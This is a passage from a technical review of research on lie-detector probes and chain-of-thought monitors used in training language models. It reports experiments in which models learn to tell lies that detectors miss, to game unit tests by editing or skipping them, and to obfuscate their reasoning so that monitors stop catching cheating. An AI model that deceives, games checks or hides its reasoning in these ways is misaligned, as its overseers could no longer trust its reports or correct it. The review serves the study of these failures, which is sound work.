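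Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features of a language model besides truth were likely to behave so consistently. But swapping p⁺ and p⁻ does not change the loss, so the loss cannot distinguish a probe that marks true statements from one that marks false ones. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that features unrelated to truth also satisfy the constraint.

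A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "river". If the probe returns 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the word is present, and the reverse when it is absent, the probabilities always add up to 1 and are never uncertain. That satisfies the loss even though the probabilities don't depend on which answer is true. A real probe can only find features available in the activations, and it tends to find prominent ones. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the original method assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, which may not be true.

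This makes the probe risky to use as a reward. If it has found what a user believes instead of what is true, training the model to score well on it would reward sycophancy, and the loss would not reveal the problem because it was already close to zero. To detect the mistake, a developer needs labelled questions on which the truth and the rival feature disagree, such as questions where the user is known to be wrong, but the method was meant to avoid the need for labels.

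### Forecasts that agree with one another

Forecasting is a useful test case because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues asked language models for the probabilities of related events and checked the answers against ten rules of logic and probability. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, for example, and no event can be more probable than something it implies.

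They measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a candidate wins and a 60% chance that the candidate does not. By those forecasts, a ticket that pays a dollar if the candidate wins is worth 50 cents, and a ticket that pays a dollar if the candidate does not win is worth 60 cents. A trader who sells both tickets at those prices collects $1.10 and has to pay out on exactly one of them, so the trader makes 10 cents whether or not the candidate wins.

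Paleka and colleagues compared these violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Across forecasters, the average violation had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. Violations of a rule linking conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, at 0.92 and 0.71. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the overall correlation. But the combined violations predicted the Brier score better than error rates on MMLU did.

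Andrews and Sarkar (2026) later found an even closer link in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models about future stock returns and ranked the models by coherence and by accuracy. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. So consistency can be a good check on the accuracy of forecasters that nobody has trained to be consistent.

Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions, adjusts the forecasts so that a trader could not profit from inconsistencies between them, and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other rules. The researchers warn that a model trained on consistency could exploit the checks, since a forecaster that gives 50% for every question satisfies several of the rules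 perfectly.

Making forecasts consistent need not improve the one the developer cares about. Moving the forecasts of 50% and 60% to the nearest consistent pair gives 45% and 55%. This slightly lowers the sum of the squared errors, from 0.610 to 0.605 if the candidate wins and from 0.410 to 0.405 if the candidate loses. But if the candidate wins, the squared error on the original question rises from 0.25 to about 0.30.

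*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reconciling forecasts from a system based on GPT-5.1. The table shows the changes relative to the original forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of rules about sums |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without training it | +4.0% | −100% |
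| Average ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model on outcomes and consistency together | −9.3% | −86% |

The first two methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one improved their accuracy and the other reduced it. Averaging improved accuracy more than either method but left over half of the violations in place. The trained model did best, but it was trained on actual outcomes and given the reasoning behind every forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%. The result supports using consistency alongside true answers, but it does not show that rewarding consistency alone would improve accuracy.

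Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested a forecaster before and after reinforcement learning, using the questions and rules from Paleka and colleagues. Violations, measured by the profit a trader could make from them, fell 15% overall, although violations of the negation rule increased.

### Telling a consistent liar from a truth-teller

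Forecasts can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar explain why using a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A trader can make no guaranteed profit from a set of forecasts exactly when some probability distribution fits them all, even if that distribution is wrong. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% therefore passes every such check.

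Consistency checks catch careless lies. Suppose a model believes that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning by at least one point and a 30% chance of winning by at least five. If it lies by reversing every probability, it reports 40% and 70%. The probabilities it reports for each claim and its negation still add up to 100%, but a win by at least five points can't be more likely than a win by at least one. A model that lies more carefully works out what would follow if the falsehood were true and answers accordingly, so its answers are as consistent as honest ones.

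Questions with known answers can separate the two if they are logically connected to the disputed claim. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but a model says it opened in 1940. The model can consistently say that the bridge was not yet open in 1935 and was five years old in 1945. But if the developer has a dated photograph of traffic on the bridge in 1936, they can ask the model whether anyone could have driven across it that year. The model must either deny something the developer knows or contradict its own date. A model that is honestly mistaken about the date would fail the same questions, so the developer still has to check that the model gives the correct date under ordinary prompting, as Pacchiardi and colleagues did.

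A developer can test for sycophancy by asking the same question several times and changing the answer the user suggests. For example, the user could ask for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 and suggest 6, then 8, then 9. A model that always agrees will contradict itself across these versions, although it may answer any one version the same way every time. The methods that chose among responses to a single prompt never compared answers across versions, so a flattering response could pass every time.

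If a developer trains on these added questions, the model may learn to tell the truth only where someone can look up the answer. The developer would need to hold some of the connected facts out of training to test for this. Even then, the method works best for claims with many checkable consequences, and a model's statement about what it would do if nobody were watching has very few.

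## Experiments that put lie detectors into training

When a model describes what it would do if nobody were watching, a developer has few facts to check the statement against. The model's activations may offer better evidence, and the developer can build a probe to read them with only responses that people have already labeled honest or deceptive. Researchers have used such probes to train models as well as to test them. Some of the trained models lied less than before, but one lied in more than 90% of its answers and rarely set off the detector.

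### How a probe works and why its accuracy can change

Cundy and Gleave's probe is linear, which means that it computes a weighted sum of the activations. If h is the list of activations that the probe reads, it returns the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · h + b

The developer runs labelled responses through the model, records h for each, and chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for the deceptive responses and low for the truthful ones. This does not change the model. A sum of 2 gives p = 88%, and a sum of −2 gives p = 12%. Cundy and Gleave found that such probes had an area under the curve of 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.995 on one with 70 billion.

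These figures come from prewritten responses read by an unchanging model. Training can make them obsolete in two ways. First, it changes which responses the model gives. A detector that catches 90% of the lies in a dataset misses the other 10%, and if training rewards the kind it misses, the model may soon tell almost no other kind. Second, training changes the model's activations, so detector weights that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

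Activations can drift in this way even if nobody trains on the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probe scores while a model learned from a coding reward. The score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe fitted before training, but only to 0.792 for a probe refitted at each stage.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that a probe can still rank cases correctly after its threshold stops working. They gave a small model logic puzzles and rewarded it for claiming, without proof, that a conclusion followed from the rules. In ten training runs, the model ended up making this claim about almost every puzzle. A probe fitted before training still separated the true claims from the false ones, with an area under the curve of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores for the false claims had shifted, and at its original threshold the probe classed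 55% to 98% of them as true. A developer could have used new labels to see where to move the threshold.

### A labelling scheme built around a lie detector

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes an early attempt to turn a probe into a reward. Papadatos and Freedman fitted a sycophancy probe to a reward model's activations and subtracted its score from the reward. They then had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and kept the comment with the highest reward out of up to 32 for each poem. Choosing from more comments made the selected comment more sycophantic under the ordinary reward and less sycophantic under the penalized one. They used the new reward only to select comments, so the experiment could not show what a model would learn from it.

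Cundy and Gleave trained models using a lie detector to decide which responses deserve a thorough human review, a scheme they call Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD. They did this because thorough reviews are expensive. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the work, Cundy estimates that searching one transcript of a coding agent thoroughly for deception could cost thousands of dollars. But a labeller who looks less closely may prefer a model that falsely reports success to one that admits failure.

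For their experiments, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 conversations written by language models. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a faulty filter has caused an entertainment app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks the app's AI about rumours of a problem. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened. They count an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

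They fitted the probe on 5% of the examples, using the true labels, and simulated labellers for the rest. If the detector flags an answer, a careful labeller reviews it and penalises lies. If it does not, a cheap labeller judges the answer and prefers lies. The resulting rewards are 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The simulation turns these rewards into a preferred and a rejected answer for each pair, with some randomness:

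P(lie preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_truth − R_lie))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected one 12% of the time.

Suppose the detector catches a share t of all lies. A model that lied without regard to the detector would earn 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average, which exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if t is below one third. But a model that told only lies the detector misses would earn 2 each time, however rare such lies were. Unless the detector is perfect, telling these lies is therefore the best strategy, and the experiment tests whether models learn it during training.

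Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on the preference dataset scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore try answers that aren't in the dataset. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only the answer pairs already in the dataset, and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

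### Which conditions produced honest models

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% of the trained model's answers once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75% of lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. The table shows three of the models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Algorithm | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
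|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model already gave deceptive answers to 22% of the prompts, often where the background facts described it as compromised or where the lie was harmless. So the first GRPO model was clearly more honest than the original. For DPO, a rate just under 25% would be no improvement, so its main advantage was avoiding the worst outcomes.

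At a detection rate of 57%, a model that lied indiscriminately would earn an average reward of about 0.3, compared with 1 for telling the truth. The second GRPO model must therefore have learned to favour lies that the detector misses, and its detector scores confirm this. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO models had no chance to learn this because they were trained on only one pair of answers per question and got no scores for their own attempts.

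An accurate detector helps partly because it leaves the reward model few undetected lies to learn from. Out of 60,000 deceptive answers, a detector that catches 70% lets 18,000 through with high rewards, while one that catches 99% lets through only 600. A reward model may not learn from 600 examples what undetected lies have in common. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact rewards instead of noisy preferences, GRPO generally produced more deception at a given detection rate, so a more accurate reward model may need a more accurate detector.

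A stronger KL penalty also reduced deception under GRPO. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, and the deception rate fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The penalty's strength mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and it made no significant difference under DPO.

### What the detector still picked up

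Nearly all answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector's threshold used in training, but many scored well above the truthful answers in the dataset. Cundy and Gleave conclude that a lower threshold could still catch such lies, but would also cause more false alarms.

Suppose a lower threshold catches 80% of the lies and flags 10% of the truthful answers. A truthful answer would then be 4.5 times as likely to pass as a lie (a likelihood ratio of 90/20). At the old threshold, almost every answer passes, whether truthful or not, so the ratio is close to 1. In 100 answers from the model that lied 93 times, the new threshold would raise about 74 correct alarms and one false one. In 100 answers from the DPO model, which lied 15 times, it would raise about 12 correct alarms and 8 or 9 false ones. To find such a threshold, the developer would need to know which of the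 trained model's answers were lies.

### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave saw no clear effect of size among models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In June 2026, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues) extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion weights and Chinese Qwen models with up to 32 billion. The trend could have gone either way, because lies are easier to distinguish from truthful answers in larger models' activations, but larger reward models may also be better at learning which lies go undetected.

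The researchers found that larger models told fewer undetected lies. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the 1-billion-weight Llama to 14% in the 405-billion-weight one. The trend was clear for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, even excluding the largest model, which they trained only once. For Qwen, it was clear at detection rates of 90% and 99% but not at 70% or below.

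To compare models fairly, Hollinsworth and colleagues always counted undetected lies using a fixed probability threshold of 99.9%. This threshold is lenient and caught only about 80% of lies in the 2025 study, so some of the lies in the 14% might have set off the stricter detector used during labelling.

Part of the improvement seems to come from larger models already being more honest when reinforcement learning began. Hollinsworth and colleagues had first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and the KL penalty then kept it close to that fine-tuned version. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of this initial honesty on the final deception rate from the effect of the reward model's preference for undetected lies. At detection rates up to 80%, that preference grew stronger with model size, as they had feared. But at detection rates of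 at least 90%, the larger models finished with less undetected deception than they had before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning also helped.

The researchers also tested a cheaper scheme, SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without asking a careful labeller. In the 2025 study, early results suggested that deception might rise again under this scheme at the highest detection rates, because false alarms punish honest answers. In the larger study, results were similar with and without careful labellers: about 10 to 20% undetected deception at detection rates of 90% or more.

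### Detectors trained on the wrong data

A developer who has no labelled lies from the task at hand has to fit the detector on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried two substitutes: MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and a list of 612 simple true and false statements. They report that detectors fitted on these produced models about as honest as before but raised far more false alarms. At a detection rate of 90%, the detector fitted on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. The one fitted on MASK flagged 3.7% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen, and the one fitted on the simple statements flagged 14% for Llama.

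At these rates, a developer with 60,000 honest answers would review 180 of them unnecessarily in one case and up to 40,000 in the other. The scheme is meant to reduce expensive labelling, so a mismatch can remove the reason for using it. The comparison also assumes that the detector catches 90% of lies on the new task. A developer without labelled lies from that task could not measure this rate and might set a threshold that misses too many lies.

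The detector's accuracy depends on which model wrote the text as well as on the text's subject. The DolusChat answers came from other companies' models. Hollinsworth and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama write its own truthful and deceptive answers for training, but kept the detector fitted on the original answers. When set to catch a large share of the deceptive answers, the detector also flagged more than half of the truthful ones. The researchers therefore advise developers who fine-tune a model on its own answers to fit the detector on such answers too.

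### How far the DolusChat results reach

Both studies train on the same artificial dataset, in which every lie contradicts something visible in the conversation. The researchers can therefore measure the outcome by having another model read each answer and judge whether it is deceptive. In the first study, that model's verdicts matched human labels 91% of the time. But visible contradictions also remove much of the need for a probe, and a model that conceals its intentions may not leave any. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that simply reads the text would do better on this dataset, and that probes need testing where the relevant information is hidden.

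The training data are also simpler than real preference data. Each pair contains exactly one lie, the simulated labellers follow a fixed rule, and nothing measures whether one honest answer is more useful than another. Because half of the answers are lies, a detector that catches 80% of them sends about 40% of all answers for expensive review. Real conversations probably contain fewer lies, so a much smaller share would go to review.

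Neither study used reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Long reasoning might make deception harder for a probe to find, though it would also produce text that monitors could check. Reasoning models now learn largely from rewards that a program can verify, such as passing tests, whereas the two studies cover only training on preferences.

### Labels, rewards and gradients

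How directly a detector affects training depends on how developers use it. Both DolusChat studies use it only for labelling, so it never scores the answers the model writes during reinforcement learning, and the model can exploit only what the reward model has learned from the labels. A more direct method is to have the detector score every new answer and make that score part of the reward. The most direct method is to use the gradient of a probe's score to adjust the model's weights so that its activations score lower.

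Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to label training data for a small model that had not yet received alignment training. The model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, the probe chose the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model on these pairs. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. After training, two probes held out of the process still had an area under the curve of 0.94, and two newly fitted probes had 0.93. When an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but the held-out probes had 0.87 and the newly fitted ones 0.77. Training without a probe therefore seemed to harm the probes more. Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and describe their results as noisy, so the comparison needs repeating.

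A second precaution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes an answer, the copy reads it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The same text always gets the same score, so the model in training can raise its score only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write problems of suitable difficulty, uses the same arrangement so that the reward depends only on the text.

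This closes off only one route to evasion. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the detector ran on a frozen copy of the model and was used only for labelling, yet GRPO still produced a model that lied in 93% of its answers, so these precautions are not enough if the detector misses many lies. A frozen copy also processes answers generated by the trained model, and if that model has acquired a goal or learned a fact since the copy was made, the copy's activations may not reflect it.

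The third precaution is to penalise drift from the starting model. The same penalty strength allows different amounts of drift in different models, so Hollinsworth and colleagues continuously adjusted the strength to hold the divergence near 0.15, which they note is twice the final value in one published training run. However, Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the most advanced models will accept a strong penalty, because recent training methods for reasoning use ever weaker ones. A penalty also preserves any dishonesty already in the starting model.

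### Rewards from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire put probe scores directly into the reward to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false factual claims in long answers. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims by searching the web, and fitted probes to predict its verdicts.

One pair of probes finds the claims in an answer and estimates which are false. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim. Two more probes judge whether the retraction or correction deals with the error. These probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, and their scores supply the main part of the reward. The researchers also rewarded readable, on-topic responses. They estimate that computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini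 had checked everything.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only the remaining 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors when no probe was running, which is the best measure of what it had learned to do unaided.

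Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the model had merely become evasive. It made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), its scores on standard tests barely changed, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time. When the researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, it made essentially no difference whether the activations came from the trained model or the frozen copy, although they had thought the probes might work less well on the trained model's activations. This comparison used a single training run and tested only whether the probes still ranked corrections properly, not whether a fixed threshold would still work.

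The evaluation also uses the same grader as the training, Gemini. If Gemini tends to label a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes will have learned to do the same, and the evaluation will not count those claims as errors. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by checking many of Gemini's verdicts by hand.

This was an easier test than DolusChat, because no part of the reward favoured false claims. Cundy and Gleave's cheap labellers preferred lies, so a model that lied without being detected got more reward than an honest one. Prasad and colleagues suggest that learning to correct errors was easier for Gemma than learning to fool the probes, but that further training might change this.

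### Training through the probe itself

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used the most direct of these arrangements, with gradients and no frozen copy. The researchers penalised the model whenever a probe detected signs of harmful or dishonest behaviour in the model's current activations, and added a KL penalty on ordinary requests. They kept the probe fixed in one version and, in another, refitted it after every update, using the same labelled examples but the model's new activations.

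With a fixed probe, training against harmfulness drove the penalty to zero, but the model went on complying with harmful requests. With refitted probes, harmful compliance fell sharply, but the models hardly ever refused outright, since a probe can penalise signs of a bad response without specifying a good one. Instead, they often treated the request as harmless, such as a question about cooking, or produced garbled text.

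In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one refitted linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, any of which could trigger the penalty. Its answers stayed coherent, and its general abilities did not suffer. The figures are probably a little too favourable because the researchers picked the version of each model that scored highest on these same prompts, but this is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.28.

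New linear probes fitted to the models trained with refitted probes could still distinguish honest from dishonest answers, with an area under the curve of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as for the original model. This is contrary to Mowshowitz's warning that a model trained against a detection technique will learn to defeat it. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite a 2026 result by Fel and colleagues in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even though training used its score, provided that no gradient passed through it.

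Researchers trained the new probes on lies they had instructed models to tell, and the main test used more lies of that kind. The probes scored almost perfectly, but this does not show how often they would catch the lies that Qwen3-14B still tells under pressure.

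## Experiments that train models against monitors of their reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought needs no access to activations, and developers can build one by telling an ordinary language model what to look for. But the monitored model writes the text that the monitor reads, so if training penalises certain passages, the model may stop writing them and keep the behaviour they describe.

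### What a monitor catches when nobody trains on it

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested a reasoning monitor while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model. The model had to add features to a small codebase until it passed all the unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of the code). The monitor was GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer, prompted to look for attempts to pass the tests without writing working code.

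During training, the model found two exploits that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Both left recognisable traces in the code, so the researchers could find the cases afterwards with a text search and calculate how many the monitor had caught. They compared two versions of the monitor.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both exploits together | Share of flags confirmed by the text search |
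|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Letting the monitor read the reasoning cut the share of missed cases from 40% to 5%. The last column understates the precision of both versions, because the monitor checked for any kind of cheating while the text search recognised only these two exploits. The monitor flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them, and also flagged rarer exploits that worked on a single problem. Nobody knows how many exploits it missed entirely, though the researchers say they came across few.

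Baker and colleagues repaired the weaknesses that the monitor helped them find, and the two exploits soon became rare. Mowshowitz's warning about indirect pressure applies to such repairs. The team acknowledged the risk but had found no evidence of it.

### When the monitor's verdict enters the reward

Baker and colleagues next trained a less advanced model on similar coding tasks. They deliberately made it possible for the model to edit the tests, but instructed it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests with the model's edits in place but failed at least one after they undid those edits. This definition misses other kinds of cheating, such as hard-coding the expected answers, but editing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily.

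The monitor was again GPT-4o, but this time it read only the model's reasoning. When the reward depended on the tests alone, the model cheated more and more often. Halfway through training, the unchanged monitor was catching almost every case because the plan to cheat was now more explicit in the model's reasoning.

The researchers then trained another copy of the model, which earned the reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This copy produced more honest solutions than the first model throughout training, and it cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

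The penalty improved the model but eventually ruined the check. To see when the damage began, Baker and colleagues took models trained with and without the penalty and let each attempt a problem until the monitor accepted an attempt, up to 32 times. Early in training, the penalised model gave more honest solutions, and its accepted attempts contained no more cheating than the other model's. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among the penalised model's accepted attempts began to rise quickly, while the other model's rate stayed low.

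One drawback of selection was that, halfway through training, the unpenalised model often made 32 attempts without producing one that the monitor accepted, because it cheated so often and said so. The penalised model nearly always produced an accepted attempt. But the unpenalised model's failures are useful to a developer, since they show that something has gone wrong.

Training on a monitor's verdicts can make the cheating it misses more common, while using the same verdicts to select attempts only lets that cheating through. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 20 are honest solutions, 76 are cheating that the monitor catches and 4 are cheating that it misses. Selection keeps 24 attempts, a sixth of which are cheating. Reinforcement learning rewards the same 24 attempts, which makes the model produce more like them. If the missed kind of cheating is easier to learn than honest programming,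 or works on more problems, it can grow from a sixth of the rewarded attempts to most of them.

A developer who stopped training a quarter of the way through would have had a better model that was no less safe. Baker and colleagues could identify this point because they had planted the weakness and had a program that detected when the model used it. Without such a measure, a developer can't tell when to stop, because the number of flags falls both while the model is improving and while the monitor is losing its ability to detect misbehavior. The researchers therefore think it may be safer not to train models against monitors of their reasoning, even if the models are somewhat weaker or more expensive as a result.

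The experiment made obfuscation easier in two ways. A monitor that also read the model's actions would have seen it editing the tests. Editing a test also takes little planning, whereas a complicated exploit may require the model to write out its steps. Complicated exploits may become easier to hide over time. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that better pretraining improves what models can work out without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write in their reasoning.

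### The same low score from very different models

Baker and colleagues compared a penalised model with an unpenalised one. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) repeated training with identical settings but different random seeds, and found that the seed alone could determine whether a model mostly cheated.

One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem had one test that the model could see, which determined its reward, and two hidden tests. The model could therefore earn the reward with a program that only returned the answer to the visible test. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the visible test and failed at least one hidden test.

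The monitor measured how early the model's reasoning settled on the final answer, rather than judging the wording of the reasoning. A model that copies an answer from the test can settle early because it does not have to work anything out. The monitor cut the reasoning short, had the model answer immediately from the fragment, repeated this four times and counted how often the result matched the model's final answer. One version cut the reasoning at five points, and another, which took less computation, cut it only once, after the first quarter. On attempts from a model trained without a monitor, these versions separated cheating from honest attempts with an area under the curve of 0.75 and 0.73, respectively.

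Zhou and Tao then penalised attempts that settled on an answer earlier than the model's other attempts at the same problem. They ran each version three times.

| Monitor used in training | Median score after training | Cheating attempts in each run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98% |
| Five cuts | 0 in all three runs | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| One cut | 0 in all three runs | 9%, 13%, 93% |

Only the hidden tests showed which models mostly cheated. A developer relying on the median score would have judged all six monitored runs equally successful, and the average score was no better a guide. With one cut, the run that cheated in 93% of attempts averaged 0.02, while the other two averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

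Zhou and Tao point out that their penalty made a low score easy to reach, because it compared attempts only with one another, not with an absolute standard. Three runs of each version are also too few to estimate reliably how often either outcome occurs. The three runs with less cheating may not have been stable either, since training ended after 120 steps and one of the other runs did not shift toward more cheating until step 96.

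### Whether activations still reveal the cheating

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested whether a probe that played no part in training is still useful to a developer whose reasoning monitor has stopped working. It also reproduced OpenAI's result on open models, which matters because outsiders could not examine the internal systems used in the original experiment.

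The researchers trained models on MBPP coding problems, which the models could solve honestly, and on a puzzle about finding the largest island in a grid, where the models could earn the reward only by cheating. The researchers rewarded the models both for completing the task and for satisfying a monitor of their reasoning. The models learned to satisfy the monitor and kept cheating. Linear probes on the models' activations during the reasoning still caught a large share of the cheating.

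This is the result a developer would hope for from a held-out check. The reward depended on what the model wrote, so training did not directly reward changes to the activations that the probes relied on. But a developer would also have to measure how many honest attempts the probes flag after training.

The position where a probe reads activations also matters. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* found that cheating weakened the connection between activations during the reasoning and activations during the answer. Zhou and Tao saw a probe fail completely because of its position. They had validated it at the end of the model's code, where it had an area under the curve of 0.78, but during training their software applied it after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully. In that position, the probe's score was practically zero from the first recorded step, and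 the models in all three runs cheated in at least 95% of their attempts. Because the probe had never given a usable reading there, training did not teach the models to evade it.

### Penalties that apply only to the final output

One response to Baker and colleagues' results is to penalise only what the model finally says or does, not its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, an ICLR 2026 paper, found that this can change the reasoning too. The researchers call this effect feedback spillover and give two mechanisms for it.

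Penalizing what a model writes in its output can also change its reasoning, for two reasons. First, the same weights produce both, so a model that learns to leave something out of its output may learn to leave it out of its reasoning too. Second, the output depends on the reasoning. A model that has just written about a shortcut is more likely to mention it in its answer and lose reward, so training makes that reasoning less likely.

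The usual training formula shows how the second mechanism works. Let g_r be the gradient that makes the model's reasoning more likely, and g_o the gradient that makes its output more likely. After each response, ordinary training moves the weights in proportion to

(R_task + R_pen)(g_r + g_o)

where R_task is the reward for completing the task and R_pen is the penalty, a negative number, for what the output says. The penalty ignores the reasoning but still multiplies g_r. Suppose that two responses each earn 1 for completing the task. One discusses a shortcut in its reasoning, mentions it again in the output and loses 0.6. Training then reinforces its reasoning with a weight of 0.4 and the other response's reasoning with a weight of 1.

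The researchers' remedy for this, called reward targeting, removes the penalty from the reasoning's share of the update:

R_task g_r + (R_task + R_pen) g_o

Both pieces of reasoning now have a weight of 1. This doesn't change the fact that the reasoning and the output share model parameters, so the researchers also tried using two separate models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that writes the output. Under the ordinary formula, the mind still loses reward whenever its reasoning leads the face to say the wrong thing, so a developer has to combine the remedies to block both routes.

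The researchers tested them on three tasks, averaging ten runs for each result.

| Task and model | What the penalty targeted in the output | What happened to the reasoning | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a puzzle answer that is available only in the checking program (Qwen3-8B) | Mentions of the checking program | It mentioned reading the answer there less often, though the model still did so | No spillover, and the task reward stayed high |
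| Factor the derivative of a polynomial (a Qwen model with 14 billion weights) | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
| Answer questions whose random "correct" answers appear only in a hint (Qwen3-4B) | Mentions of the hint | It mentioned the hint much less often, though the model still used it | Mentions stayed about as common as without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero |

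The paper describes the remedies as improving both monitorability and task performance, which holds for two of the three tasks. On the third, each remedy used alone preserved the mentions but lowered the reward. The penalty in the polynomial task targeted writing out the expanded derivative, and the model really did stop doing this, so the result is not a case of hidden misbehaviour. The researchers accept this and treat the result as evidence that an output penalty can change how a model reasons.

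Their earlier research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), reports results for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the task with the checking program. A language model scored from 0 to 1 whether the reasoning discussed reading the program. The average score was about 0.32 without a penalty and 0.13 with one. The model completed 93.8% of tasks without the penalty and 82.6% with it. In a single run four times as long, the average score fell to 0.05 and the model completed 87% of tasks, recovering some of the lost performance.

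Using two models would also increase the computing power needed for training, which the researchers estimate would at most double. Their own unoptimised runs took 30% longer. Using a smaller face model could reduce the extra computation, since its task is easier.

### Carry-over to tasks outside the training set

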